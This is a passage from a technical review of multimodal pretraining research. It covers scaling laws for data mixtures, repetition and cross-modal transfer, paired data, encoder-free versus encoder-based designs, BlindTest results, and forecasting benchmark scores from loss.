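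Text seems to tolerate much more repetition. In *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints*, Sedova, Seto and colleagues (2026) trained more than 2,000 text models on a small repeated collection, such as 50 million tokens of German, mixed with fresh English. The loss on German was lowest after as many as 15 to 20 passes. An earlier rule of thumb, based on models that repeated their entire dataset, was a limit of about four passes.

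The two results measure different things. Sedova and colleagues looked for the number of passes that gives the lowest loss when there is no more German text, while R* compares a repeated token with a fresh one. A tenth pass can be worth very little compared with fresh data and still lower the loss. But the formulas also differ in their ceilings, and the fresh English can't explain that, because the vision and audio runs contained fresh text too. The difference may come from the type of model. Khandelwal and colleagues cite recent work in which mixture-of-experts models overfitted repeated text faster than dense ones, and the German experiments used dense models.

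Khandelwal and colleagues give an example that shows why "two passes" is a poor rule to apply blindly. They imagine training a 120-billion-parameter model on 15 trillion tokens, with 15 trillion text, 1 trillion vision and half a trillion audio tokens available. If all three modalities matter equally, then under their law the best mix uses only 9.7 trillion of the text tokens, with 2.6 passes over the vision data and 5.3 over the audio. Repeating audio also helps by raising its share of training, which gives it back some effective size. However, the law assumes that repetition never does harm, whereas Sedova and colleagues saw the loss on German rise after too many passes. The imagined model is also 14 times larger than any used to fit the law and trains on 100 times as many tokens.

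When good data is scarce, a developer can also accept slightly worse data. Sedova and colleagues tested this by varying how strictly a quality filter selected web pages. After 30 billion tokens, training on pages from the 90th to the 99th percentile of quality gave a loss of 2.33 on the target data, compared with 2.80 from repeating only the top 1%.

### Which data helps which

The third change is transfer between modalities. If the coefficient v from one modality to another is positive, data from the first makes each token of the second count for more, and if v is negative, it makes each token of the second count for less.

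| Effect of | on text | on vision | on audio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | – | −0.58 | −0.10 |
| Vision | −0.56 | – | −0.80 |
| Audio | +0.15 | +0.13 | – |

In a mixture of 1 trillion text tokens and 100 billion vision tokens, the vision data cancels the benefit of about 50 billion text tokens. Vision also does the most damage to audio. Audio's positive effects on text and vision are too uncertain to rely on. When Khandelwal and colleagues refitted the law on parts of their data, these two coefficients varied by more than their average size, so they treat audio as having no effect on text or vision. The small effect of text on audio is also uncertain, since it averaged −0.41 in one set of refits.

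The negative effect of text on vision combines two opposite effects. The vision loss covers both image understanding, where the model predicts a caption after seeing the picture, and image generation, where it predicts the picture's codes after reading the caption. When Khandelwal and colleagues fitted the two separately, the effect of text was +0.40 on understanding and −0.72 on generation. Audio also helped understanding (+0.35) and barely affected generation (+0.05). The combined figure would therefore mislead a developer who only wants a model to understand images.

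Transfer is also the part of the law that the data supports least. Removing the repetition term raised the typical fitting error by 49%, and removing the capacity term raised it by 38%. Removing transfer left the typical error unchanged and raised the worst error from 2.2% to 2.6%. When Khandelwal and colleagues fitted the law to the five smaller model sizes and predicted the largest, the version without transfer had a slightly smaller worst error than the full law. So the evidence that modalities compete for capacity is good, but the signs in the table are less reliable.

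The law predicted individual losses well, with eight of the nine held-out predictions within 2.6%. A law about mixtures should also predict the difference in loss between two mixtures, and the two test runs that continued from a text-only model can be used to check this. Images and sound made up 80% of the 50 billion added tokens in the first run and 20% in the second. The differences below are the first run's loss minus the second's, in nats.

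| Loss on | Predicted difference | Measured difference |
|---|---|---|
| Text | +0.03 | +0.19 |
| Vision | −0.37 | −0.27 |
| Audio | −0.28 | −0.28 |

The law predicted the change in audio performance almost exactly but overstated the change in vision by about 40%. It also failed to predict most of the decline in text performance, because its formula doesn't account for which tokens came last in training.

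### The same data in a different order

Liew and colleagues put the order of training into their law. A model first trains on text alone, then on a blend in which a fraction R of the tokens comes from image data. If the first phase has zero length, the law describes early fusion. Most of their experiments used a model with 300 million parameters, and they fitted the loss on each kind of data with

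$$L = L_0 + A\,D_{\text{base}}^{-\alpha} \pm B_0\,\rho(R)\,\Phi(D_{\text{cpt}})$$

The first two terms are an ordinary scaling law for one model size. D_base counts all the tokens so far, but tokens of another kind count at an exchange rate. For the loss on captions it is

$$D_{\text{base}} = \text{caption tokens} + 0.013 \times \text{text tokens}$$

By this measure, about 77 text tokens lower caption loss as much as one caption token does. The other exchange rates are much closer to one.

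| Loss on | One token of | Counts as |
|---|---|---|
| Captions | text | 0.013 caption tokens |
| Captions | documents with images | 0.18 caption tokens |
| Documents with images | text | 1.34 tokens of such documents |
| Text | documents with images | 0.77 text tokens |
| Text | captions | 0.44 text tokens |

Plain text and documents with images can nearly stand in for each other. Captions are the exception, because training on them teaches the model a fair amount about text, while training on text teaches it almost nothing about captions. That small effect is closer than it looks to the positive effect of text on image understanding. In a blend of nine text tokens to one caption token, the text makes the caption data count for 12% more under the exchange rate, and would make it count for 43% more under the coefficient of Khandelwal and colleagues. Both effects are positive, but far too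 small for text to replace captions.

The last term of the law describes the shift that follows when the model moves to a new blend. It lowers the loss on the image data and raises the loss on text. Φ grows from 0 towards 1 as the second phase continues, B₀ is the largest possible shift, and ρ says how much of it a given blend produces:

$$\rho(R) = \frac{kR}{kR + 1 - R}$$

k is 1.95 for caption loss and 0.105 for text loss. This difference makes moderate blends attractive. In a long second phase with half captions and half text, caption loss falls by 0.33 nats, about two-thirds of the possible reduction, while text loss rises by 0.07 nats, only a tenth of the possible increase. At 80% captions, the reduction in caption loss grows to 0.44 nats, but the increase in text loss triples to 0.22 nats.

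If the total amounts of text and captions are fixed, their order doesn't change D_base, and only the shift can change the final loss. Liew and colleagues tested this by keeping both amounts fixed and starting the captions at different points in training.

| Text used before captions begin | Caption share afterwards | Caption loss, 300 million | Text loss, 300 million | Caption loss, 1 billion | Text loss, 1 billion |
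|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 45% | 1.149 | 3.410 | 0.966 | 3.026 |
| half | 63% | 1.098 | 3.457 | 0.930 | 3.079 |
| three-quarters | 78% | 1.049 | 3.534 | 0.903 | 3.159 |
| all | 100% | 0.990 | 6.314 | 0.871 | 5.854 |

As the law predicts, showing captions later in training lowers the caption loss and raises the text loss. In the last row, a final phase without any text severely damaged the model's ability to predict text. Liew and colleagues left such extreme blends out of their text fit, and their law does not cover them.

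Delaying captions until three-quarters of the text was done lowered caption loss by 0.100 nats in the smaller model and 0.063 in the larger one, while raising text loss by about 0.13 in both. Across the sizes tested, the caption benefit shrank roughly with the square root of model size. Early fusion therefore looks better as models grow, especially since the lower caption loss did not reliably raise scores on vision benchmarks.

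The shift term also explains the increase in text loss that the other law failed to predict. With the constants Liew and colleagues fitted for captions, a second phase with 80% non-text data should raise text loss by about 0.21 nats, and one with 20% by about 0.02. Khandelwal and colleagues' predictions of text loss were too low by 0.19 and 0.03 nats, respectively. The two studies used different tokenisers, data and types of model, so the close match must be partly luck. Still, it suggests that a mixture law needs a term for the order of the data whenever the mixture changes during training.

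### Why such laws might hold

These formulas are curve fits, and researchers chose their shapes largely by trial and convenience. In *Explaining Data Mixing Scaling Laws*, Dai and Zheng (2026) try to derive one. They assume that each domain consists of skills whose frequencies follow a power law, so a few are common and many are rare. They also assume that all domains share the common skills, such as basic grammar, while each rare skill belongs to a single domain.

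A model of limited size can learn only a limited number of skills, so it learns those that reduce its training loss most. When a domain gets more weight, learning its rare skills reduces the loss more, so the model learns them in place of rare skills from other domains. Suppose two domains are alike and the loss on each is inversely proportional to the number of its skills learned. Each domain then gets capacity in proportion to the square root of its weight, so a domain with 10% of the data gets 25% of the capacity. The effective sizes that Khandelwal and colleagues fitted at a 10% share range from 19% to 66%, with values both below and above this 25%.

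A second effect comes from the amount of data. Even if the model has room for a skill, it will learn it badly from a handful of examples. The full law for domain i is

$$L_i = c_i\,x_i^{-b_i} + \frac{A_i}{(D h_i)^{a_i}} + E_i$$

where x_i is the capacity that the domain wins in the competition and D·h_i is the number of its tokens. The second term favours giving extra weight to domains that are hard to learn.

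This law was tested on 64 text models with a billion parameters each, trained on different mixtures of 17 domains. It predicted the losses of held-out mixtures with an average error of 1.5%, compared with 2.2% for the additive law of Shukor and colleagues, and it used 85 constants instead of 595. That is decent evidence for the mechanism, since a wrong theory with so few constants would probably fit worse. But the tests used only text. It is doubtful that text and image codes share a base of common skills, and the split between understanding and generation suggests that they share few. Captions draw on the same language skills as other text, which would explain why text helps a model predict captions but hinders it in predicting pictures.

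The proposed scaling laws differ on whether the mixture still matters in very large models. In the additive law, the gap between two mixtures never closes, however large the model or the dataset. In the laws of Dai and Zheng and of Khandelwal and colleagues, the mixture affects only the terms for limited model size and limited data, which shrink to nothing as both grow. Khandelwal and colleagues reason that with unlimited capacity and unlimited data of the right kind, other data should do no lasting harm. This seems right for a domain that is in the mixture, because a large enough model could recognise the domain from context and predict it as well as a specialist would. The additive law's permanent gap is more plausible for a domain missing from the mixture. The experiments stop at around 10 billion parameters and can't show which account is correct, but under both, the mixture matters at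 any budget a developer can afford.

### Whether chosen weights beat equal ones

If mixtures have predictable effects, a calculated mixture should beat the simplest naive one, uniform sampling, which gives every domain the same weight. *Paired Multimodal Scaling Laws* (Ma and Narayanan, 2026) cites a 2025 comparison of text-mixing methods by Mayee Chen and colleagues, in which no existing method consistently beat uniform sampling. Chen and colleagues attributed this to the formulas' failure to capture how domains interact.

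In some later results, however, calculated weights beat uniform ones. Shukor and colleagues found this for text, multimodal and vision models, and Dai and Zheng found it in four text experiments. In *MaD-Mix*, Xie, Tonin and Cevher (2026) worked on instruction tuning, the stage in which a model trains on questions with answers. Their method derives the weights from a model's internal representations of each dataset, which takes less than one GPU-hour. On images and text, it matched hand-tuned weights with 22% fewer training steps. When they added video, it beat uniform sampling with a third of the steps. They still describe uniform weights as a potentially strong baseline.

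Some successes for calculated mixtures leave the objection unanswered. *DecoupleMix* (Xie, Guo and colleagues, 2026), a ByteDance study, searched for the best ratios with a 4-billion-parameter vision-language model, adjusting one category of data at a time. The average score on 16 benchmarks was 1.4 to 2.0 points higher than the baseline's, and the study reused the ratios for a 32-billion-parameter model without retuning. But the baseline pooled all the datasets in proportion to their size, so the large ones dominated it. Uniform sampling might have closed some of the gap.

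Dai and Zheng's theory explains well why uniform sampling is hard to beat. If competition for capacity were the only effect, the best training weights would equal the weights the developer gives each domain in the final goal. Most comparisons use the plain average over all domains as the goal, so uniform training weights would be best. A calculated mixture could then beat uniform sampling only by taking advantage of differences in how hard the domains are to learn.

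On this account, calculated weights should help most when the goal is narrower. This fits an experiment in which Shukor and colleagues trained four text models with 7 billion parameters on 150 billion tokens each. Weights chosen to lower the loss on OpenHermes, a small collection of high-quality text, gave a score of 37% on the exam questions of MMLU. Weights chosen to lower the average loss across the training domains gave 32%, uniform weights gave 30%, and the dataset's original proportions gave 25%, which is the level of guessing. The four models scored about the same on several other tests.

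The complaint about missing interactions is harder to dismiss. The additive law sums separate contributions from each domain, with no term for two domains that are useful only together. Khandelwal and colleagues include an effect of each modality on every other, but they still treat each source's effect as independent of the other sources. They tried a richer version in which the loss of capacity also depended on which modality was competing, and it extrapolated no better. That doesn't prove the interactions are unimportant, because a law detailed enough to describe them may have too many constants to estimate reliably from 268 runs.

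### Pictures with their words, and pictures without

Mixture weights do not capture whether the data comes in pairs. A thousand pictures with matching captions contain the same numbers of image and text tokens as a thousand pictures and a thousand unrelated captions, so a scaling law based only on token counts predicts the same loss for both. Ma and Narayanan held the amount of each modality fixed and varied how much of it came in pairs.

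Their clearest experiment asks a small network to output four digits from a picture and a sound recording, each containing four digits of its own. The answers are built to need different information:

- The first digit appears only in the picture.
- The second is only in the recording.
- The third is in both.
- The fourth is the last digit of a sum, with one number in the picture and the other in the recording. Either number alone gives no clue to the answer.

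Unpaired examples helped with the first three digits, but only paired examples helped with the fourth, however much unpaired data Ma and Narayanan added. The fourth digit requires what they call synergy, which is information available only from the two inputs together.

The network also learned synergy late. It did no better than chance on the fourth digit until it had seen about 2,900 different pairs, and about 40,000 in total counting repeats. In a second task, where a larger pretrained model had to judge whether a sentence was true of two photographs, half of the runs needed more than about 2,550 pairs to do better than chance. A smooth power law fitted to runs beyond such a threshold would wrongly predict steady progress before it.

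The order of the training data also mattered. The digit network learned the fourth digit when all its pairs came at the start of training, but later forgot it. Its loss on that digit fell by 0.15 nats when the pairs came at the end, and by 0.60 nats when they were spread throughout training.

How much pairing matters depends on the task. On a standard set of questions about photographs, synergy accounted for only 0.14 nats of the learnable information, because the wording of a question often reveals the answer. A few pairs improved results a lot on this task, and further pairing added less. To cover such cases, Ma and Narayanan propose a law with four data terms: one for information found in either input, one for each input's own information, and one for synergy, which only pairs can reduce. They fitted it to runs with less than half the data paired, then predicted the results of fully paired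 training. The best of the 16 versions they tried had an average error of 3.2%, compared with 10.4% for the best of the older formulas, extended to include pairing. The worst version did slightly worse than that older formula.

All three tasks are classification problems with a correct label, and the largest model had 210 million parameters. Pretraining on captions or on documents with images supplies billions of pairs, so a large developer who uses such data is unlikely to fall below the thresholds. The result strengthens the view that data decides what a model learns, because whether the same architecture learned the fourth digit from the same number of tokens depended on the data. But it also means that a list of mixture weights doesn't fully describe the data. In the experiments of Khandelwal and colleagues, for example, half of the audio data consisted of recordings with no text attached.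 They never varied that share, so the finding that audio does little for text may hold only for audio data with few words alongside it.

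## The case that architecture sets limits more data cannot remove

A model can learn from a picture only what reaches its trainable parts. If an earlier step turns two different pictures into identical input, further training cannot teach the rest of the network to tell them apart. This argument is mathematically sound, but whether it explains the failures of real models depends on how often its conditions hold.

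### Details that never reach the language model

Let X be a picture, Q a question about it, Y the correct answer, and Z = f(X) whatever the input stage passes on to the language model. The lowest average loss that any language model can reach from Z and Q is

$$H(Y \mid Z,Q) = H(Y \mid X,Q) + I(Y;X \mid Z,Q)$$

The first term on the right is the uncertainty that would remain even with the full picture. The second is the information about the answer that the picture contains and Z lacks. If a yes-or-no question depends entirely on a detail that f erases, and both answers are equally likely, the second term is ln 2, or 0.69 nats. More data can't reduce this term. This is an exact version of the raised floor in Han and colleagues' formula.

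The argument holds only if the input stage actually discards the detail, the input stage stays fixed, and the detail is not available elsewhere, such as in the wording of the question or in a second, enlarged view of the picture.

Resolution limits often meet all three. Shukor and colleagues shrink each image to 224 pixels a side, which would leave the lowercase letters on a letter-size page of 10-point type about 1.4 pixels tall, too small for anyone to read. Wu and colleagues cap each image at 1,536 tokens when they test their models, which would leave the same letters about nine pixels tall. If the prompt includes several worked examples, they lower the cap to 512 tokens to save space, and the letters would shrink to about five pixels. The same trained model can therefore fail a reading test because of a setting chosen at test time.

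Discrete codes impose another limit. One code from a list of 131,000 carries at most 17 bits, while a 16-by-16 patch of colour pixels takes 6,144 bits uncompressed. Most of those bits are redundant, but a tokeniser trained on photographs may well discard the thin strokes of small print.

The input layer of an encoder-free model can keep all the information in an image patch. A 14-by-14 colour patch has 588 pixel values, and the narrowest encoder-free model of Shukor and colleagues represents each token with 800 numbers, enough to preserve them all. With larger patches or narrower models, some loss is unavoidable, but training determines what is lost.

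Training a pretrained encoder along with the language model also removes the second condition, since the encoder can learn to keep a detail it used to discard. But this can lower accuracy. Shukor and colleagues started from a pretrained encoder and a pretrained language model and varied the encoder's learning rate. After instruction tuning, average accuracy was 54.1% when the encoder was frozen, 53.8% when it learned at a hundredth of the full rate, and 43.5% when it learned at the full rate, apparently because fast training destroyed more useful features than it added.

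### Models that could not count circles

*Vision language models are blind* (Rahmanzadehgervi, Bolton and colleagues, 2024) introduced BlindTest, a benchmark of visual tests that most children would pass, built from lines, circles, squares and letters. GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3 Sonnet and Claude 3.5 Sonnet averaged 58%, whereas the researchers expected people to score 100%.

| Task | Guessing | Average of four models | Best model |
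|---|---|---|---|
| Count the intersections of two lines | 33% | 57% | 75% |
| Tell whether two circles touch or overlap | 50% | 87% | 94% |
| Name the circled letter in a word | 6% | 79% | 88% |
| Count overlapping circles | 20% | 39% | 66% |
| Count overlapping pentagons | 20% | 31% | 78% |
| Count nested squares | 25% | 75% | 92% |
| Count the rows and columns of a grid | 5% | 47% | 74% |
| Count coloured paths on a small subway map | 33% | 49% | 58% |

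These failures seem to result from lost information. Rahmanzadehgervi and colleagues suspected that the cause was the common encoder-based design, in which the encoder processes the picture before the model takes the question into account. An encoder trained mostly on natural photographs might not record the exact gap between two circles.

Researchers tested whether the encoders had lost the information needed to answer by using a linear probe, a simple classifier trained to read the answer directly from the encoder's output. In two small open models, LLaVA-OneVision and Phi-3.5, the probes reached at least 99.47% accuracy on the two-circle and line-intersection tasks. The encoders had kept the information, but the language models had failed to use it. The probes covered only these two tasks and couldn't be run on the commercial models.

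Other results also suggest that the errors arise outside the encoder. Image size made little difference on most tasks. The 72-billion-parameter version of LLaVA-OneVision read circled letters much better than the 0.5-billion-parameter version, although both used the same encoder. Familiarity also affected the models' answers. When Gemini 1.5 Pro miscounted a group of more than five overlapping circles, it answered "five", the number in the Olympic logo, 99.7% of the time. Putting a word in each cell of an empty grid nearly doubled the models' accuracy at counting rows and columns, probably because most tables in their training data contained text.

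Researchers still use the test, for example in *Visual Prompt Discovery via Semantic Exploration* (2026), but recent scores are mostly for small models. As of April 2026, Wizwand's leaderboard *Visual Reasoning on VLMsAreBlind* lists 40.3 for Qwen2.5-VL (7 billion parameters), 61.9 for its successor Qwen3-VL (8 billion) and 40.2 for GPT-5 Nano. The prompts and scoring may differ from those of 2024, so these scores are best compared with each other. Scores for the largest models of late 2026 do not seem to be public, and the old results are a poor guide to how those models would perform.

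Nobody has established where the gains came from. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 78%, up from 46% for Claude 3 Sonnet, but Anthropic has not disclosed what changed. Alibaba changed both the data and the design between its two Qwen models. Higher resolution is the least likely explanation, given how little image size mattered in 2024. Better training of the language side is more likely than a better encoder, given the probes and the "five circles" errors, though this is an inference from older models.

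### Training with and without an encoder

Shukor and colleagues found that models with an encoder did no better than models without one when both started from random weights, which suggests that the encoder's design isn't valuable in itself. They compared encoder-free models of 0.3 to 3.4 billion parameters with encoder-based models of 0.3 to 3.7 billion. As compute grew, loss fell at almost exactly the same rate in both, with exponents of −0.0492 and −0.0494 respectively. The encoder-free models were slightly better at small sizes, but the difference shrank as the models grew.

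Encoder-free and encoder-based models are hard to match fairly because an encoder adds both parameters and compute, so Shukor and colleagues matched them in three ways. The encoder-free models did best when total parameters were equal and were also ahead at equal compute. When the language models were the same size and the encoder was extra, the encoder-free models were ahead only on training mixtures with many documents that interleave text and images. After instruction tuning at the 1.5-billion scale, the encoder-free model averaged 47.6% on five question-answering tests, compared with 46.8% for the encoder-based model.

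Higher resolution also slightly favoured the encoder-free design. In both designs, at equal compute, larger images lowered the loss on captions but raised it on plain text and interleaved documents.

Most developers, however, use a pretrained encoder, and encoder-free models start at a large disadvantage to models that have one. Chen and colleagues compared them with models built on SigLIP 2, an encoder of about 400 million parameters that Google had trained on images and captions. The two families had nearly the same text loss. At 10²¹ FLOPs, the largest budget in the fit, the encoder-free models needed about 1.6 times as much compute to reach the same loss on the words that accompany images. According to the fitted curves, their loss above the floor was about 15% higher at that budget.

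The gap narrows because the encoder-free models improve faster. Their loss above the floor falls as a power of compute with exponent 0.378, compared with 0.300 for the encoder-based models. Chen and colleagues extend both curves and predict that the encoder-free models will catch up at about 6 × 10²¹ FLOPs (80% interval 4 × 10²¹ to 10²²). That is less than a thousandth of the compute used for a recent flagship such as Kimi K2.5. Without an encoder, a larger share of extra compute should go to model size, since the allocation exponent for this loss is 0.570, compared with 0.464 with an encoder.

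This forecast can't show whether architecture imposes a floor, because Chen and colleagues assumed that it doesn't. They fit both families with the same floor of 0.403 nats, reasoning that both predict the same words from the same pictures. They acknowledge that this assumes either design can eventually get rid of its own errors. Their six budgets span only a factor of ten in compute, which is too narrow a range to estimate two separate floors. They also kept the encoder at one size while the language model grew, so a larger encoder might delay the crossover.

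The gap also narrows on benchmarks, though less smoothly. After about 100 billion training tokens, the encoder-based models led by an average of 8.0 points at 6.1 billion total parameters, 11.4 points at 8 billion and 6.5 points at 33 billion. On DocVQA, which tests how well models answer questions about scanned documents, the lead fell from 24 points in the smallest of these models to 12 in the largest.

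### What a pretrained encoder contributes

Ge, Li and Qiu (2026) measured what each design gets from a picture in *What Does the Visual Encoder Buy?* They computed the loss on the same text with the real image, with its patches shuffled, and with a plain grey image. The difference in loss between the grey and shuffled images measures what a model learns from the patches regardless of their order, such as colours and textures. The difference between the shuffled and real images measures what it learns from the patches' arrangement, which they call layout information. This includes reading, which depends on the order of the letters.

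Two versions of a language model with 323 million parameters were each trained on 40 billion tokens, one with raw image patches and the other with a frozen SigLIP 2 encoder. They had nearly the same loss on shuffled images for five of the six image types, but the version with the encoder did clearly better on intact images.

| Image type | Loss without encoder | Loss with encoder | Layout information without | Layout information with |
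|---|---|---|---|---|
| Captioned pictures | 2.61 | 2.12 | 0.23 | 0.73 |
| Charts | 1.17 | 0.91 | 0.48 | 0.83 |
| General questions | 1.09 | 1.02 | 0.07 | 0.16 |
| Documents | 1.52 | 0.92 | 0.06 | 0.70 |
| Science and maths figures | 0.90 | 0.78 | 0.03 | 0.18 |
| Screenshots | 1.38 | 0.70 | 0.03 | 0.70 |

The encoder-free models barely read the images. Seeing the image raised the encoder-based model's accuracy on digits in answers about documents from 62% to 90%, but the gain was only 2 to 3 points for encoder-free models of four sizes. This is the opposite of what the lost-information argument implies, because the raw patches contained every pixel the encoder received. The encoder-free models did worse despite their more complete input because they lacked a way to use it.

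Three substitutes for the pretrained encoder failed in smaller runs with 158 million parameters. Doubling the supervision on document text left layout information at 0.04 nats, although this mostly repeated the same documents. Finer patches lowered it to 0.01 nats. Adding SigLIP 2's architecture with random weights gave 0.007 nats after 8 billion tokens, compared with 0.018 for plain patches and 0.47 for the pretrained encoder.

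The last result complicates the architecture view. The benefit came from the encoder's pretrained weights, which Google had obtained by training on a huge collection of images. Using a pretrained encoder is partly a way to reuse someone else's data, so comparing models with and without an encoder usually varies the amount of past training as well as the design.

Enough training does seem to make up for the lack of an encoder. On the same documents, the public encoder-free models Gemma 4 12B, NEO and Mono-InternVL had 0.53 to 0.76 nats of layout information, compared with 0.65 to 0.82 for recent encoder-based models. Across the released stages of Mono-InternVL's training, the amount rose from 0.27 to 0.72 nats. NEO and Mono-InternVL started from pretrained language models and were trained on several hundred million image-text examples, while Ge and colleagues used about 20 million. Some gap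 may remain, since an encoder-based Gemma 4 model had 0.20 nats more than the encoder-free one at the same number of image tokens, though the two also differ in size and type.

The older LLaVA-1.5 had only 0.19 nats despite its encoder. It processes images at 336 pixels a side, which would leave the letters on a full page about two pixels tall. The result is consistent with a resolution limit, although the model's encoder and training were also older.

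### Mixture-of-experts as a design choice

A mixture-of-experts model can hold more knowledge than a dense one at the same compute per token. In experiments by Shukor and colleagues, mixture-of-experts models clearly beat dense models with the same number of active parameters. Models that learned which expert to use also beat models that reserved one expert for images and another for text.

In *Beyond Language Modeling*, a study by Meta and New York University, switching from a dense model to a mixture-of-experts lowered text perplexity from 15.06 to 12.49 with the same data, token count and compute. That drop is 0.19 nats, as large as many of the mixture effects in the previous section. Image generation also improved. *Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining* (2026) also found that a mixture-of-experts beat a dense model on the same data mix. These comparisons hold compute fixed but not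 memory, because the mixture-of-experts models store many more parameters.

A model's architecture also affects how much data each modality needs. In the dense models of *Beyond Language Modeling*, the optimal number of parameters grew with compute to the power of 0.47 for text and 0.37 for images, so extra compute for images should go mostly to more data rather than a larger model. The optimal ratio of image data to text data would be 14 times as high at 100 billion parameters as at 1 billion, and 51 times as high at a trillion. A single training run of a dense model therefore cannot be optimal for both text and images.

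With a mixture-of-experts, the exponents were 0.41 and 0.36, which imply multiples of only about 5 and 10, counting active parameters. The change came almost entirely from text, which now needed more data, while the amount of image data needed stayed about the same. The image loss here measures how well the model generates pictures from a frozen encoder's features. Chen and colleagues' finding that removing the encoder favours larger models concerns a different loss, the one on accompanying words.

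### Which gaps shrink

People who doubt that architecture matters much reply that performance gaps between designs are largest in small, briefly trained models, which are also the ones researchers can afford to compare. They are right about many of the reported gaps.

| Gap | Effect of larger models | Effect of longer training |
|---|---|---|
| Encoder-based behind encoder-free, both from scratch (Shukor and colleagues) | Shrinks | Little change |
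| Dense behind mixture-of-experts (Shukor and colleagues) | Shrinks | Not separated |
| Training from scratch behind starting from a language model (Shukor and colleagues) | Not tested | Closes on captions within 100 billion multimodal tokens; other data may need up to a trillion |
| Encoder-free behind pretrained encoder, overall loss (Chen and colleagues) | Shrinks as compute grows | Shrinks as compute grows |
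| Encoder-free behind pretrained encoder, layout information in documents (Ge and colleagues) | No change up to 1 billion parameters | Shrinks slowly |
| Image data needed relative to text (*Beyond Language Modeling*) | Grows, more slowly with mixture-of-experts | Not applicable |

Reading is the hardest of the learnable gaps to close. If layout information kept growing at the rate Ge and colleagues measured, their small encoder-free models would need about 130 billion tokens to match the encoder on charts and more than 900 billion on documents. But the growth may not be so steady. In Chen and colleagues' larger models, multimodal loss fell slowly at first and then dropped sharply. During the drop, the share of a middle layer's attention on the image rose from 22% to 65% in one model. Chen and colleagues' fits also predict that encoder-free models will catch up first on science figures and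 charts, and much later on screenshots, documents and captions, which is roughly the same order as the layout gaps.

A model cannot read a page shrunk to 224 pixels, however much it is scaled up. Developers can usually remove limits of this kind by raising the resolution and processing more tokens. The rest of the evidence supports a weaker claim, that architecture changes how much data and compute a model needs to gain an ability. This can still determine whether the model gains that ability when the data runs out or the training budget is fixed.

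### What "fixed architecture" has to mean

Testing whether data alone can add an ability requires keeping everything else the same. Wu and colleagues did this with matched pairs of models, giving one model in each pair filler tokens instead of images. The order of the data, the length of the input and the position of every word stayed the same, so only the visual content differed.

A comparison of two ordinary datasets can't match quite that much, but it should hold these constant:

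- **The input path.** This covers resolution, patch size, the tokeniser and the cap on tokens per image, in testing as well as training.
- **The starting weights.** Replacing one pretrained encoder or language model with another brings in different past data, even if the two networks have identical layouts. The choice of which parts to freeze also has to stay the same.
- **Total and active parameters, and the routing between experts.** Equal active parameters can conceal a large difference in storage.
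- **The optimiser, learning-rate schedule and batch size.** Ge and colleagues trained the same model with two batch sizes and got losses of 1.432 and 1.433. But the run with smaller batches correctly predicted the leading digits of 44.6% of screen coordinates, and the other only 39.5%.
- **The training budget, in a stated unit.** Equal tokens and equal images can be incompatible. When Ge and colleagues halved the width of their patches, each image took four times as many tokens, and the same budget covered about a third as many images.

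Comparisons between successive commercial models rarely meet any of these conditions. For instance, the jump in BlindTest scores from Qwen2.5-VL to Qwen3-VL can't show that better data taught the newer model to count circles.

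## Whether lower loss means better benchmark scores

Researchers can often forecast a model's loss to within a percent or two, but users care about its answers. Some developers treat lower loss and better answers as nearly the same thing. *GPT 4.5*, a set of notes on an OpenAI staff discussion about training that model, quotes the claim that "Lower test loss means greater intelligence". It also quotes a joke that a model is its loss on OpenAI's internal code, which was not in its training data.

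Lower pretraining loss predicts better benchmark scores fairly well for models that share training data and differ in size or length of training. It is a less reliable predictor when the data mixture changes, and it does not reflect what a model learns after pretraining.

### Two ways to forecast a score

The two-stage method predicts loss from compute with an ordinary scaling law, then converts the loss into accuracy with a second curve. That curve is usually S-shaped:

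$$\text{Accuracy} = b + \frac{a}{1 + e^{k(L - L_0)}}$$

Here b is the score from guessing, a + b is the highest score the curve allows, L₀ is the loss at the curve's midpoint, and k sets how steep the curve is. When loss is high, the model scores about as well as guessing, and a small drop in loss has no visible effect on the score. Near L₀ the same drop raises the score quickly, and near the maximum score the curve flattens again.

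The direct method skips the loss. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, a study from Apple, propose

$$-\ln Q = \frac{A}{C^{\alpha}}$$

where Q is the share of correct answers, C is the training compute, and A and α are constants fitted separately for each benchmark. On multiple-choice tests they first correct for guessing. If guessing scores 25%, for example, a score of 70% counts as (70 − 25)/(100 − 25), or 60%. The resulting curve is also S-shaped, but it has only two constants and no intermediate step in which errors can build up. The disadvantage is that compute is its only input, so it can't compare two datasets until someone has trained a series of models on each.

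### How a steady improvement can look like a jump

Suppose a maths problem takes ten steps, and a model gets credit only if all ten are right. If the model gets each step right independently with probability p, it solves the problem with probability p¹⁰. Suppose also that the loss per step, −ln p, halves with every tenfold increase in compute.

| Relative compute | Loss per step | Accuracy per step | Problems solved |
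|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 45% | 0.03% |
| 10 | 0.4 | 67% | 1.8% |
| 100 | 0.2 | 82% | 14% |
| 1,000 | 0.1 | 90% | 37% |
| 10,000 | 0.05 | 95% | 61% |
| 100,000 | 0.025 | 98% | 78% |

On a test of 100 such problems, the smallest model would almost certainly score zero and the next about two. Someone who saw only these scores would conclude that the ability appeared suddenly at around 100 times the starting compute, although the accuracy of each step had been rising all along.

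The example also gives a possible reason why the direct law works. The negative logarithm of p¹⁰ is ten times the loss per step, so if the loss per step follows a power law in compute, −ln Q follows the same power law with a larger constant. Real problems are less simple, since steps are rarely independent and some answer keys are wrong.

Krajewski and colleagues leave out runs that score less than five points above chance, because scores that low are too noisy to help the fit. This would exclude the two smallest models in the table above. A developer who can train only models of that size has almost no whole-problem scores to extrapolate from, but could still measure accuracy per step.

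Researchers still dispute how much of the "emergence" seen in language models comes from such metrics. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) accept Schaeffer and colleagues' (2023) argument that changing the metric sometimes removes the jump, but they also cite later work in which some jumps remained. Loss itself can also fall suddenly, as the multimodal loss did in some of Chen and colleagues' larger models, and a different scoring rule would not remove that drop.

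### Where scores have followed a curve

Krajewski and colleagues tested the direct law in 130 training runs, using text models with up to 17 billion parameters trained on up to 350 billion tokens. For the main test they used 20 training tokens per parameter. They fitted the law to runs of up to 6 × 10²¹ FLOPs and predicted the scores of runs with up to 6.7 times as much compute.

| Method | Average relative error | Average error in points |
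|---|---|---|
| Direct law | 2.0% | 1.5 |
| Two-stage, S-shaped curve | 6.4% | 4.7 |
| Two-stage, straight line | 6.7% | 4.4 |

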